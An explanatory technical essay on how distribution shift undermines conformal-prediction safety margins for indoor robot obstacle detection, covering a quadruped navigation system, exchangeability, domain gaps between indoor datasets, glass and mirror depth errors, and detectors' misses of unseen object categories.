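# Distribution shift in robot perception: why calibration on one set of environments may not transfer to unfamiliar indoor scenes

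## How a robot perceives a room and what calibration adds

An indoor mobile robot has to know where obstacles are to cross a room without hitting them. Many current robots use a learned perception model, a neural network that engineers train on labelled images or depth scans so that it can estimate where objects are in a new scan. These estimates contain errors, which usually grow when the rooms, furniture or lighting differ from those in the training data. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), the report on a robot perception competition, describes this pattern across all five of its tracks. Accuracy was strong on familiar data but fell noticeably when sensors, viewpoints or robot platforms changed.

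One protection against perception errors is a safety margin. Engineers run the model in a sample of rooms where they know the true position of every object (the ground truth) and measure the errors in its estimates. They then enlarge every predicted obstacle by a distance that would have covered most of those errors. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets this distance so that it has a stated probability of being large enough. That probability holds only if the rooms where the robot works resemble the sample in a precise sense. A difference between those rooms and the sample is called a distribution shift.

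### From a depth image to a movement

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous machine into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. The Unitree Go1, a small commercial four-legged robot, illustrates each stage. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) presents a navigation system built for this robot, and the extended version (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, April 2025) adds a second kind of perception model and faster trials.

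The robot's camera records colour and the distance to each visible surface. It has a 70-degree field of view and works between one and five metres, so a single reading covers only part of the room. The reading also misses anything hidden behind a chair. Software converts the distances into a 3D point cloud.

A detector then converts the points into objects. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença, 2026), a survey of detection under changed conditions, writes the output for an input $x$ as a set of triples $(b_i, c_i, s_i)$, each containing a box, a class label such as "chair", and a confidence score. For avoiding collisions, the position and size of the box matter far more than the label, since a chair labeled as a table still blocks the way. The Go1 system keeps the 15 most likely boxes and treats everything inside them as occupied.

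Some systems don't detect individual objects. In the 2025 version, Mei and colleagues also used an occupancy model, which estimates the distance from each point in space to the nearest surface. Points where this distance is below a threshold count as occupied, and the software flattens them into a grid seen from above. A grid can follow the outline of a chair that stands at an angle to the walls, whereas a box aligned with the walls would include much of the empty floor around it.

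Either output goes into an occupancy map, which marks each part of the floor as free, occupied or unknown. Once one reading marks a spot as free, the Go1's map keeps it free, even if other readings mark it as occupied. Obstacles that looked too large from one side therefore shrink on the map as the robot moves around them. But if one reading misses a chair leg, the leg is also removed from the map for the rest of the run.

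The planner looks for a path through the free part of the map. If the goal is out of sight, it picks a temporary goal on the edge of the free space and continues from there. It also rejects any movement that would make a collision unavoidable. It then outputs a velocity command, the robot moves, and the cycle starts again from the new position within about half a second.

Nothing in this chain checks the perception model. The planner treats the map as correct, so its safety rules protect only against obstacles that appear on the map. The dangerous error is a misdetection, in which the system marks an obstacle, or part of one, as free space.

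### A room of chairs

In the experiments, a Go1 robot has to cross an 8 m by 8 m room to a goal about 7 m away, with one to five chairs placed at random. The chairs come from 3D-Front, a public collection of computer models of real furniture. The researchers generated 400 such rooms in a simulator, which provides the ground truth automatically.

The researchers computed a nonconformity score for each room, a number that increases with the model's error. The score is the smallest distance by which the predicted boxes must grow on every side to enclose every visible chair, from every viewpoint in a fixed set. With N = 400 rooms, this gives scores $U_1$ to $U_N$. The researchers allowed a failure rate of ε = 0.15, and conformal prediction returned a margin of q = 0.75 m. For the trials on the physical robot, they used 0.73 m.

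A margin of three quarters of a metre on each side turns a box half a metre wide into one two metres wide. Some of the physical trials included passages about 1.8 m across, and the enlarged boxes left the robot roughly 0.4 m of each. Engineers therefore cannot simply double the margin to be safe in unfamiliar rooms, because large enough boxes would block every path. The failure rate means that the enlarged boxes may leave part of a visible chair uncovered, from at least one viewpoint, in at most 15% of rooms. It does not mean that the boxes miss 15% of chairs, or that the robot collides in 15% of rooms, because a robot can pass an uncovered chair leg without touching it.

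Later papers adapt this idea. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) represents predicted obstacles as ellipsoids and calibrates a scaling factor large enough for the ellipsoid to cover the true points. *KEPT* (2026), a method for enclosed spaces and poor sensing, calibrates for each cell of the map and contrasts this with the single worst-case score per room that Dixit and colleagues use.

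### Three sets of data

Discussions of "new" environments often run together three collections of data.

The training data determine what the perception model has learned. The Go1's detector came pre-trained, so most of its training took place before the task of detecting chairs in an 8 m room was chosen. The calibration set consists of the 400 labelled rooms and is used only to set q. Engineers keep it separate from the training data because a model fits the examples it was trained on more closely than new ones, so a margin computed from those examples would be too small. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents the standard recipe, which uses half the data to fit the model and the other half to calibrate it. The third set of data comes from the rooms where the robot works. These rooms normally have no ground truth, so nobody can measure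 the robot's errors there directly.

The detector's accuracy depends on its training data, while the guarantee on its margin depends on the calibration set, and a room may resemble one collection but not the other. Suppose the training data contain thousands of scanned offices but no room like the simulated ones used for calibration. The detector may do badly among the simulated chairs, but the margin is still sound there because the detector's errors in the calibration rooms make q larger. In an office, the same detector may do well, but its margin comes from rooms of chairs and carries no guarantee among desks and partitions.

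The term "out-of-distribution" means little until someone says which distribution they mean. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the domain engineers designed the detector for. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is within that domain, but the model hasn't learned it.

Every room the robot works in is "unseen" in the sense that it was not among the 400 calibration rooms, and conformal prediction is designed to handle this. A chair that was not in the calibration rooms causes no difficulty as long as it comes from the same source, by the same random process, as the chairs in those rooms.

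### Three uses of the word "calibration"

Roboticists calibrate a camera by measuring its lens's focal length and distortion, and its position on the robot's body, so that each pixel corresponds to the right direction in space. This calibration only addresses geometry, so a robot with a perfectly calibrated camera can still fail to detect a chair.

Machine-learning researchers calibrate confidence scores. Deshmukh and colleagues call a detector calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. Scores often stop matching accuracy when conditions change. They can become too high or too low, by amounts that vary with the object's class and size, and the usual corrections need labelled data from the new conditions.

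Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores would not make a robot safe. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) points out that a missed object has no confidence score. Suppose a detector returns 100 boxes, each with a score of 0.8, and 80 of them correspond to real objects. Those scores are perfectly calibrated, even if the detector missed 50 chairs in the same rooms.

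A predicted box can also count as correct without being safe. Evaluators usually divide the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two cover, and they often accept a value of 0.5. A box that covers half a chair and nothing else reaches 0.5, so it counts as a correct detection even though the map shows the other half of the chair as free space.

A calibrated margin addresses whether the enlarged boxes contain the obstacles, which is what matters for planning. Mei and colleagues tested in simulation whether confidence scores could do the same job. They enlarged each box according to one minus its confidence, so that less certain boxes grew more. With this method, the robot reached its goal in 97% of trials, compared with 90% with the conformal margin. But the supposedly free space overlapped a real obstacle in 67% of trials, compared with 7%, and the robot collided in 3%, compared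 with none. With so many misdetections, the low collision rate was partly due to luck in where the robot walked.

### Exchangeability

The guarantee behind q depends on exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues call a sequence of random quantities exchangeable if every ordering of it is equally likely. Here the sequence is the calibration scores $U_1$ to $U_N$ followed by the score of the next room the robot enters. If these N + 1 scores were shuffled, their values would not help an observer guess which one came from the new room. The new score is therefore as likely to be the smallest as the largest, and a margin that exceeds most of the calibration scores will probably exceed the new one.

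If an engineer draws 401 of a hotel's 500 rooms at random, calibrates in 400 of them and sends the robot into the last, the 401 rooms are exchangeable, no matter how unusual the hotel or how poor the detector. Independent draws from one distribution, such as the simulator's random rooms, are also exchangeable.

Suppose the engineer calibrates in 400 hotel rooms and then sends the robot into an office. The order of the rooms is no longer arbitrary, because the office always comes last. If the office's clutter produces larger errors, its score will tend to rank near the top of the list.

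The condition can also fail in less obvious ways, and it arguably failed in the Go1 experiments. The simulated calibration rooms held one to five chairs, while the 30 physical test rooms held four to eight, in layouts that included deliberate clusters and narrow paths. The eight chair models in the test rooms appeared in neither the training data nor the calibration set. The researchers argue that depth measurements differ little between simulator and reality, and the robot stayed safe in 90% of these trials, above the 85% target. This is encouraging evidence about those 30 rooms, but the theorem does not guarantee the result, because it covers new draws from the simulator's distribution.

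Calibration can become less reliable over time, just as it can when a robot moves to a different building. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), which uses conformal thresholds to flag failures of a two-armed robot, lists changing surroundings, operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment.

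### Kinds of shift

In this section, x is what the sensor records and y is the correct answer, which here means the objects present and the space they fill. Hodge and colleagues define several kinds of shift according to which part of the relation between x and y changes.

In covariate shift, the probability of each kind of input, p(x), changes, while the probability of each answer given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. One example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Indoors, dim lamps or a blurred lens would cause the same kind of shift.

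In label shift, some kinds of object become more or less common, so p(y) changes, but objects of each kind look the same as before. For example, an office may have more tables and fewer chairs than the calibration rooms. In the extreme case, the new room contains a kind of object that was absent from the earlier data.

Under concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer. For example, a depth camera whose beam passes through glass may detect no surface in a gap between two walls. In a house, this reading nearly always means an open doorway, but in an office with glass partitions it may well mean an obstacle. Accounting for changes in lighting or furniture counts will not reveal the difference.

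A change in viewpoint, such as a lower camera or a different angle of approach, alters how every object looks even if nobody has touched the room. The robot can also cause this itself, because its perception influences its path and its path determines what it views next. Dixit and colleagues call this closed-loop distribution shift. Even small displacements can reduce performance. *HAF-VLA* (2026) reports that moving the target table by 30 cm in household tasks lowered a humanoid robot's average task score by 13.3 percentage points with the paper's own control model, and by 30 points, to 40%, with the comparison model π0.5. These scores measure perception and movement together, so they do not show how much of the loss came from vision.

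Real rooms usually combine several kinds of shift. A move from a house to an office changes the light, the mix of furniture, the meaning of some readings and the angles from which the robot views things. Coverage is at risk when a shift raises the scores, but not every shift does. An almost empty room breaks exchangeability as surely as a crowded one, but it is likely to produce smaller errors, so a margin of 0.75 m is wider than necessary there.

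Suppose the robot from the chair experiments enters a living room with a glass coffee table, a floor lamp and toys on the carpet. It enlarges every box by 0.75 m as before, and nothing in the calculation of q indicates that the room is unusual. The 85% applied to rooms drawn in the same way as the 400, so we can't use it to determine how likely the enlarged boxes are to cover every obstacle in this room.

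## What differs between indoor scenes, and how much accuracy it costs

A furnished living room differs from a simulated room of chairs in its furniture, layout, surfaces and lighting all at once. To measure how much one of these differences reduces accuracy, researchers have to change it while holding the others constant, which is hardly possible in real buildings. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) partly did this in *Investigating Domain Gaps for Indoor 3D Object Detection* by generating rooms in a simulator, where they could swap the furniture and keep the layout.

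### Training in one kind of room and testing in another

The detector in these experiments was VoteNet, a common design from 2019. It samples points from a point cloud and predicts the centre of the object each point belongs to. Where many of these predictions ("votes") cluster, the network proposes an object and gives it a box and a label. VoteNet infers a whole object from the visible part of its surface, using regularities in its training data. If those regularities don't hold in a new room, the boxes are misplaced or missing.

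Zhao and colleagues trained VoteNet on one dataset, tested it on another, and compared the result with a VoteNet trained on the second dataset's own training rooms. They report mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. To compute average precision for one category, such as chairs, an evaluator ranks the predicted boxes by confidence and works down the list, recording at each step the share of boxes so far that are correct (precision) and the share of real chairs found so far (recall). Average precision is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over categories. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box reached 0.25, which is looser than the common 0.5.

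Two of the five datasets, ScanNet and SUN RGB-D, come from real rooms. ScanNet has about 1,500 rooms, each filmed with a moving depth camera whose images were merged into a nearly complete model. SUN RGB-D has about 10,000 scenes, each captured in a single depth image. 3D-Front contains synthetic rooms arranged by human designers, and it also supplied the chairs for the Go1 experiments.

The researchers generated the other two datasets themselves. ProcTHOR-OD consists of 10,000 simulated rooms laid out by a program. ProcFront keeps those layouts but replaces the objects with 3D-Front furniture models of the same category and similar size.

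| Main difference | Trained on | Tested on | mAP | mAP if trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan quality | ScanNet | SUN RGB-D | 23.6 | 45.7 |
| Layout | ProcFront | 3D-Front | 30.4 | 79.5 |
| Object shape | ProcTHOR-OD | ProcFront | 25.9 | 54.7 |
| Synthetic to real | ProcTHOR-OD | ScanNet | 18.9 | 46.3 |
| Synthetic to real | 3D-Front | ScanNet | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| Synthetic to real | 3D-Front | SUN RGB-D | 9.9 | 45.5 |

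VoteNet lost between about half and four-fifths of its score in every comparison. The rows use different lists of categories, so comparing the gaps is not a reliable way to rank the causes. For layout and object shape, the paper's text and tables give different figures. The figures above come from the tables, where the category scores do average to the totals. A detector trained on many datasets at once might lose less than VoteNet, which was trained on one at a time.

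### Missing points

A camera that moves around a room records a chair from several sides, but a single depth image records only the surfaces facing the camera, and a table may hide some of those. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* (2025) attributes the large structural differences between ScanNet and SUN RGB-D point clouds to this. It adds that detectors working directly on points depend heavily on the geometry of their training dataset.

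When VoteNet was trained on full scans and tested on single images, its accuracy fell more for some objects than for others. It scored 38.5 on chairs, compared with 71.5 for the version trained on single images, and 20.1 on nightstands, compared with 62.2. Zhao and colleagues attribute the loss to scan quality, but the two datasets also contain different rooms, and SUN RGB-D's images come from four different sensors, so some of the loss may have other causes.

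Each image from a mobile robot's camera captures only one side of the furniture, so it is closer to a SUN RGB-D image than to a ScanNet model. A detector trained only on complete scans would therefore encounter a shift to partial views everywhere, even in a room from its training data.

### Layout

Detectors also learn how objects are usually arranged, such as nightstands next to beds and chairs at desks. A network can use these patterns to find objects that are hard to recognise from their points alone, but the patterns become misleading when the arrangement changes.

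In the layout comparison, the loss of accuracy varied widely by object type. VoteNet scored 95.5 on beds after training on the program's layouts, close to the 100.0 it scored after training on the designers' rooms in 3D-Front. On lamps it scored 0.3 against 95.5, and on cabinets 0.9 against 74.7. A detector trained only on lamps that stand on floors and tables, for example, may miss lamps that hang from a ceiling. TV stands were the only objects on which the transferred detector did better, scoring 21.1 against 0.6 for the one trained on 3D-Front. Without TV stands, the transferred detector would average 31.6 and the one trained on 3D-Front 89.4.

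"Layout" here includes crowding and object proportions as well as arrangement. The generated rooms hold about 24 labelled objects each and the 3D-Front rooms about six. The researchers also stretched or shrank each 3D-Front model to fit the space of the object it replaced. The gap between 30.4 and 79.5 is therefore probably larger than the drop in accuracy that rearranging the same furniture would cause.

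### Object shape

Replacing the furniture with new examples of familiar categories, while keeping the layouts, reduced the score from 54.7 to 25.9. Beds, which VoteNet had found easily in unfamiliar layouts, fell from 85.6 to 33.1. Desks fell from 56.2 to 3.6, while sofas fell less, from 87.1 to 63.3.

The ProcFront furniture was new, and it also came from a different source. The change in source is why a margin's guarantee may no longer hold. A robot calibrated in one company's offices would face the same problem if it moved to another company's.

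Homes differ between countries, but there seems to be little recent measurement of how much accuracy detectors lose as a result. Simulators may not help much yet. *PRISM* (2026), a study of household robots in five simulated apartments, acknowledges that its objects lean towards contemporary Western homes, with limited variety in furniture styles and room layouts. A calibration set built from similar objects would contain few low tables or floor cushions, so the margin would hardly reflect the detector's errors on them.

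### Synthetic and real rooms

The largest drops in accuracy came when VoteNet was trained on synthetic rooms and tested on real ones. The simulated point clouds sample every surface evenly, with no gaps from scanning, and the surfaces lack the texture of real materials. Layouts and furniture also differ, so these comparisons combine most of the differences above.

VoteNet did a little better in ScanNet's real rooms after training on more data. On the eight categories that both tests share, it averaged 18.9 after training on ProcTHOR-OD and 14.0 after training on the smaller 3D-Front. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement to the size of the dataset.

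The Go1's margin also relies on simulated rooms, but they were used for calibration rather than training, which changes the likely direction of the error. A detector trained on real scans may do worse in the simulator than in a real room, which would make the calibrated margin wider than necessary. But the margin would be too narrow if the simulator left out something that causes large errors in real rooms, and glass is a likely example.

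### Glass and mirrors

A depth camera pointed at a glass door may return no reading or measure the wall behind the glass. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation*, collected 917 indoor images that contain glass. They found each pane's true position by marking points on its frame and fitting a plane through them. In 316 of the images, the camera's depth readings were wrong by more than 3% on average across the whole image.

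Models that estimate depth from colour images also did badly on these 316. The average error was 26% of the true distance for MoGe-2, 39% for Metric3Dv2 and 50% for UniDepthV2. The researchers' own method, which combines a depth model with the camera's more reliable readings, reduced the error to 17%, which would still be about half a metre at a distance of three metres.

Zheng and colleagues then recorded a building lobby with a phone and built a floor map from the raw depth. The map showed the glass doors as open space, and a planner drew a path through them. With the corrected depth, the planner drew a path around the doors. On the Go1's map, a single reading that passed through the glass would leave the door marked as free for the rest of the run.

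According to *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026), reflections from shiny floors and glass can make a robot detect obstacles that don't exist and miss real boundaries. The paper also warns against filling every gap in the depth data with a plausible surface, because a wrong surface can be more dangerous than a region marked as unreliable.

A depth camera pointed at a mirror measures the distance light travels by way of the reflection, so a reflected chair appears to stand behind the wall, with open floor in front of it. *When Depth Lies* (Yin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can cope with this. The test used 1,011 images of indoor and outdoor scenes with mirrors, glass and other reflective surfaces. When asked whether moving in a given direction risked a collision, the best of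 ten models answered 61.1% correctly, compared with about 90% for people and 33.3% for guessing. Adding the depth image lowered the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 52.6% to 36.0%. These scores can't be converted into a margin because the models don't draw boxes, but the drop suggests that a model can rely on a depth reading it would do better to ignore.

### Lighting, blur and camera position

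In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one visual condition at a time in simulated kitchens. They tested GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The four tasks included washing lettuce and stacking bowls in a cabinet, and each had 20 starting situations. They paired each changed run with an unchanged run that had the same objects, starting state and random seed. The model succeeded in 73.8% of the unchanged runs.

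| Change | Success, mild (%) | Success, medium (%) | Success, strong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light at 80%, 60% or 40% of normal | 72.5 | 76.3 | 71.3 |
| External camera turned by up to 2°, 6° or 10° | 73.8 | 55.0 | 60.0 |
| Robot's starting position off by about 2, 5 or 10 cm, with some rotation | 66.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
| Increasing blur | 55.0 | 22.5 | 0.0 |

Blur was by far the most damaging change. At the strongest level, no run that had succeeded with clear images even reached the first step of its task. Dimmer light made almost no difference to the average, but it did change individual outcomes. Of 80 runs in the darkest condition, ten that had succeeded now failed and eight that had failed now succeeded. The levels for different changes aren't physically comparable, and dimming every lamp evenly doesn't reproduce low sun through a window.

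These figures measure the whole control system, so they can overstate or understate the effect on perception. A slightly wrong starting position can make a grasp fail even if the robot perceives everything correctly. A robot can also succeed when its perception is incomplete. *PRISM* randomly deleted 40% of the objects from the list its planner received, and task success fell by only 10%. Wang and colleagues also selected tasks that GR00T N1.5 could already do fairly well, and two other models failed too often in normal conditions to be worth testing.

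In tests of a detector alone, blur similarly lowered accuracy much more than a change in brightness did. *Generalized Diffusion Detector* (2025) tested a detector on altered street photographs. The detector's mAP was 34.7 on clear images, 34.4 after a change in brightness, and between 3.4 and 26.8 under four kinds of blur.

### The same room an hour later

Perception can also change within one room. For *Same Scene, Different Story*, Jaykumar P, Kadosh and colleagues (2026) recorded 100 real indoor and outdoor scenes before, during and after a person rearranged the objects. The depth camera was handheld, so the viewpoint and lighting varied too. The researchers then compared the three recordings of each scene.

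Results for all ten models that estimate depth from single images changed significantly between recordings, and the effect was large by the usual statistical convention. Yet the average quality of the best model, Metric3D V2, was 0.72 before, 0.72 during and 0.71 after, on a scale from 0 to 1. A systematic shift can therefore break exchangeability while barely changing an average score. Whether the shift matters for a margin depends on how the largest errors changed.

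### Why a fall in mAP does not give the new margin

Engineers can't calculate how much to increase q from a drop in mAP from 48 to 13, because mAP averages over objects, while q depends on the worst error in each room. Since the Go1's boxes must enclose every visible chair, a single missed chair can determine a room's score. With ε = 0.15, q must be at least as large as the scores of 85% of the calibration rooms.

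Suppose each of the 400 rooms contains five chairs, and the detector misses one chair in 40 of the rooms, or 2% of all chairs. Only 10% of rooms are affected, which is within the allowed failures, so the margin q can stay at 0.75 m. Now suppose worse conditions double the number of affected rooms to 80. The detector misses 4% of chairs, and its mAP falls by about two points. But 20% of rooms now contain a missed chair, which exceeds the allowed failures. In some of those rooms, a new q would have to reach from a predicted box to the far side of the missed chair, which could easily take two metres. A robot that kept the old margin would leave a chair uncovered in at least 20% of rooms.

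A detector's mAP can also drop sharply without changing q, for example if it puts its boxes in the right places but labels half the chairs as stools. The wrong labels don't affect q because the planner ignores labels. Boxes around empty floor also lower mAP, but they can't increase the distance needed to cover the real chairs.

The same problem arises in driving research. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) argues that planning depends more on the clearance around an obstacle than on how well the predicted and true boxes overlap. It identifies missed objects and overestimated distances as the errors most likely to cause a crash. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) finds that standard scores count many kinds of error the same, whatever their consequences for safety.

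*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) compared how much two detectors had to enlarge their boxes to completely cover about 90% of the true boxes in everyday photographs. On average, the sides of DETR's boxes had to become about 1.3 times as long, and those of YOLOv8's boxes 3.9 times as long. YOLOv8 kept fewer boxes per image, so each object was less likely to have a box already close to it.

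Whole-image depth scores can also hide local errors. *OptiGeo* (2026) observes that errors from glass and mirrors concentrate in small regions and often leave the rest of the scene's geometry intact. A model can therefore score well overall but be wrong about a glass door the robot is about to use.

### Confidence scores in new conditions

Studies of confidence scores are more relevant to setting a margin, because they test whether a threshold chosen in one place still works in another. Classifiers' confidence scores can become much less reliable on new data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) trained a network on two collections of handwritten and photographed digits and tested it on a third. The average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy rose from 1.5 to 16.2 percentage points.

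Detectors can also miss objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies in which researchers chose confidence thresholds on familiar street scenes and kept them for unfamiliar ones. In one, most of the detector's errors in the new scenes were missed objects. In the other, correcting the confidence scores made them more reliable in fog, but the bounding boxes were still less accurate than in clear weather. Neither method guarantees a miss rate in the new conditions. Deshmukh and colleagues add that confidence can remain unreliable even after engineers successfully adapt a detector's internal features to the new domain.

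In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) calibrated margins directly. They trained a detector on BDD, a collection of street scenes, then applied it to another collection, CODA, and computed a new margin from labelled CODA images. The margins were designed to contain at least 60% of the true boxes, and they contained 74% on BDD and 72% on CODA. They compensated for fewer badly placed boxes on CODA, though, so they did not fully make up for a weaker detector. The 72% coverage supports recalibrating in the new setting, but it doesn't show how many CODA boxes the BDD margin would have covered.

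## Objects the detector was never trained to find

A robot in an unfamiliar living room might encounter an oddly shaped chair and a folding drying rack. The chair is a new instance of a known category. The detector has learned from many chairs, and this one probably still has a seat and legs in roughly the usual places. If nobody labelled drying racks in the training data, the rack belongs to a new category, and the detector was never trained to put a box around it. The unseen chairs in the Go1's physical trials were all new instances of a known category, so those trials provide little evidence about how well the detector finds objects like the rack.

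### Ignored, misnamed or partly boxed

A conventional detector has a fixed list of categories. If a room contains something that isn't on the list, the detector may miss it, give it the wrong label, or box only part of it.

Detectors learn to ignore some objects during training. Training images contain many unlabelled things, and the detector is penalised for drawing a box around any of them. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (2021) notes that this unlabelled "background" includes non-target objects as well as surfaces and scenery. A detector may therefore be less likely to find a drying rack if unlabelled drying racks appeared in its training images than if none did.

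*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017), an early robotics paper on the problem, points out that a detector with a fixed list of labels has to give an unknown object one of the labels on that list, often with high confidence. Mislabeling an object is a serious error for a robot that has to fetch something, but it doesn't affect the Go1's planner, which doesn't use labels.

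Even a detector without a fixed list of object types can box only part of an object. *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026) describes a robot's mapping system that recorded a server rack in an office as several computer towers. If the towers' boxes cover most of the rack, a margin of 0.75 m would probably cover the rest.

### Why a margin can't replace a missing box

Enlarging predicted boxes helps only if one of them is near the object. Suppose a drying rack stands 1.4 m from the predicted box around a chair, with no other box nearby. Enlarging the box by 0.75 m leaves it 0.65 m short of the rack, so the map shows the whole rack as free floor. The planner can't detect the error, because the map represents a missed object the same way as empty space.

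Enclosing the rack would require a q of 2 m, which would widen a chair's box from 0.5 m to 4.5 m in a room 8 m across. That value depends mostly on where the chair stands and little on the rack. Moving the chair next to the rack would lower the score without improving the detector. If the detector returned no boxes, no margin would be large enough to enclose the rack.

Some methods calibrate the number of boxes as well as their size. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* first sets a confidence threshold and then calculates the margin for the boxes that remain. One version sets the threshold so that most images keep at least as many boxes as there are real objects. This rule only counts boxes, so an extra box on a chair can make up for a missing box on a rack. Lowering the threshold also can't recover an object for which the detector never proposed a box.

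The wording of a guarantee can also exclude missed objects. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), which calibrates margins for railway signals, states that its box-by-box guarantee applies "exclusively to true positives", meaning predicted boxes that match a real object. Dixit and colleagues use a stricter score, which requires the boxes to cover every visible obstacle in the room. Their q would have reflected missed drying racks if the detector had missed them in enough of the calibration rooms, but those rooms contained only chairs.

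Missed objects give the scores a heavy upper tail, meaning a small share of rooms score far above the rest. Suppose 32 of the 400 calibration rooms contain a missed object and score at least 2 m, while all the others score 0.75 m or less. With ε = 0.15, the margin can fail in about 60 of the 400 rooms, so q is at most 0.75 m. With ε = 0.05, it can fail in only about 20, so q rises to at least 2 m. A margin between 0.75 m and 2 m would fail in as many calibration rooms as a margin of 0.75 m, because no room scores between those values.

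### Finding objects without naming them

A class-agnostic detector is meant to draw a box around every object without identifying its category. *Towards 3D Objectness Learning in an Open World* introduced one in October 2025, called OP3Det, which learns from point clouds and colour images together. Labelled 3D data cover few categories, so the researchers used the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines regions in ordinary images, to find more objects in the training scenes.

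SAM often outlines fragments, such as a cushion instead of a sofa. To reduce these, the researchers used 3D distances to choose the points at which SAM looks for objects, then filtered out the remaining fragments with a second detector. They converted the outlines into 3D boxes and added these to the human labels for training. Adding unfiltered SAM boxes lowered recall on unseen categories from 54.2% to 50.0%, whereas adding the filtered boxes raised it to 69.2%.

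The final version reached 78.8% by changing how the network combines its inputs. A component called a router sets the weight of the point cloud, the image and a mixture of the two. Once trained, OP3Det runs without SAM or a list of names.

For the tests on unseen categories, the researchers kept human labels for only the ten most common categories in each dataset. They measured recall on 36 other categories in SUN RGB-D and 50 in ScanNet. They also trained the detector on one dataset and tested it on all the labelled objects in the other. An object counted as found if a predicted box had an overlap of at least 0.25 with it.

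| Detector | Unseen categories, SUN RGB-D (%) | Unseen categories, ScanNet (%) | Trained on ScanNet, tested on SUN RGB-D (%) | Trained on SUN RGB-D, tested on ScanNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoteNet | 33.7 | 35.3 | 34.8 | 30.4 |
| FCAF3D | 65.3 | 61.7 | 59.3 | 47.7 |
| CoDA | 33.9 | 44.3 | 21.4 | 32.7 |
| OV-Uni3DETR | 62.8 | 67.6 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| OP3Det | 78.8 | 79.9 | 73.1 | 77.9 |

VoteNet and FCAF3D are conventional detectors, retrained here to separate objects from background without naming them. CoDA and OV-Uni3DETR normally take a list of object names but were given only the word "object", so the comparison doesn't show how well they perform with a good list.

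In these tests, "unseen" means only that the researchers removed the labels for a category. Objects in that category could still appear in the training scenes, where SAM could find them. A drying rack that appeared in no training scene would be a harder test.

OP3Det's cross-dataset recall fell sharply when the required overlap rose to 0.5, to 10.7% on SUN RGB-D and 37.3% on ScanNet. Recall at the looser overlap requirement is more informative for a robot with a calibrated margin, because the margin can often make up for a badly placed box but not for a missing one.

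Even by the looser measure, OP3Det missed about 21% of the objects from unseen categories in SUN RGB-D. If every room contained five such objects and the misses were independent, the detector would miss at least one in about 70% of rooms. The failure rate would be lower than that, because some missed objects would have a box close enough for the margin to cover them, but it would have to be much lower to meet a target of 15%.

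In one scene, OP3Det missed a white sofa and a white curtain in overexposed light. The researchers attribute this to their flat shapes and lack of contrast with the background. A detector can therefore miss even an obstacle as large as a sofa.

Average precision was also low on the unseen categories of SUN RGB-D, at 12.6 compared with 75.7 on the ten labelled ones. Part of this gap is artificial, since a correct box around something nobody labelled counts as an error. But boxes around empty floor, once enlarged, could still block the robot's path.

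### Detectors that take a list of words

An open-vocabulary detector takes the names of the objects to look for as text, so an engineer can add "drying rack" without retraining it. Typically, the detector converts each name and each image region into a list of numbers and gives the region the name that matches best. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that the set of names is still fixed, though when the detector is used rather than when it is trained, because somebody still has to think of each object to include.

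One study tested seven detectors that search an image for a given list of categories. It used everyday photographs and listed only categories absent from each image, so every detection was an error. The detectors averaged between 20 and 300 detections per image, though many had low confidence. With thresholds that kept 95% of correct detections, at most 22% of the detections that remained were correct. Adding more names to the list made performance worse. Some of the wrongly named boxes may have surrounded real objects, which would still help a robot avoid those objects.

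In *OV3D-Bench*, Gladkova, Peri and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors that estimate 3D boxes from single colour images. They conclude that detectors are better at locating objects than at naming them, and that naming is the main bottleneck. Indoors, the detectors often put a box in the right place but labelled a chair as a table.

Their results on locating objects are less reassuring for a safety margin. The researchers counted an object as found if any box overlapped it by 0.15, whatever its label. The best detector found 64% of objects in SUN RGB-D, 39% in a version of ScanNet with 196 categories, and 13% in Hypersim, a set of realistic synthetic rooms. Many of the missed objects were small or partly hidden, and some, such as soap dispensers, will not obstruct a robot. A depth camera would also help. But these figures don't support relying on such a detector alone to find every obstacle.

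The wording of the list also affects detection. WildDet3D, a detector trained on a million images, lost 11.4 points of mAP on real indoor scenes when its prompts changed from phrases like "a photo of a chair" to more detailed ones. Gladkova and colleagues explain that detectors trained on short phrases suppress detections when the description is longer. An engineer who changes the wording after calibration can therefore no longer rely on the old margin.

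### False detections on robots

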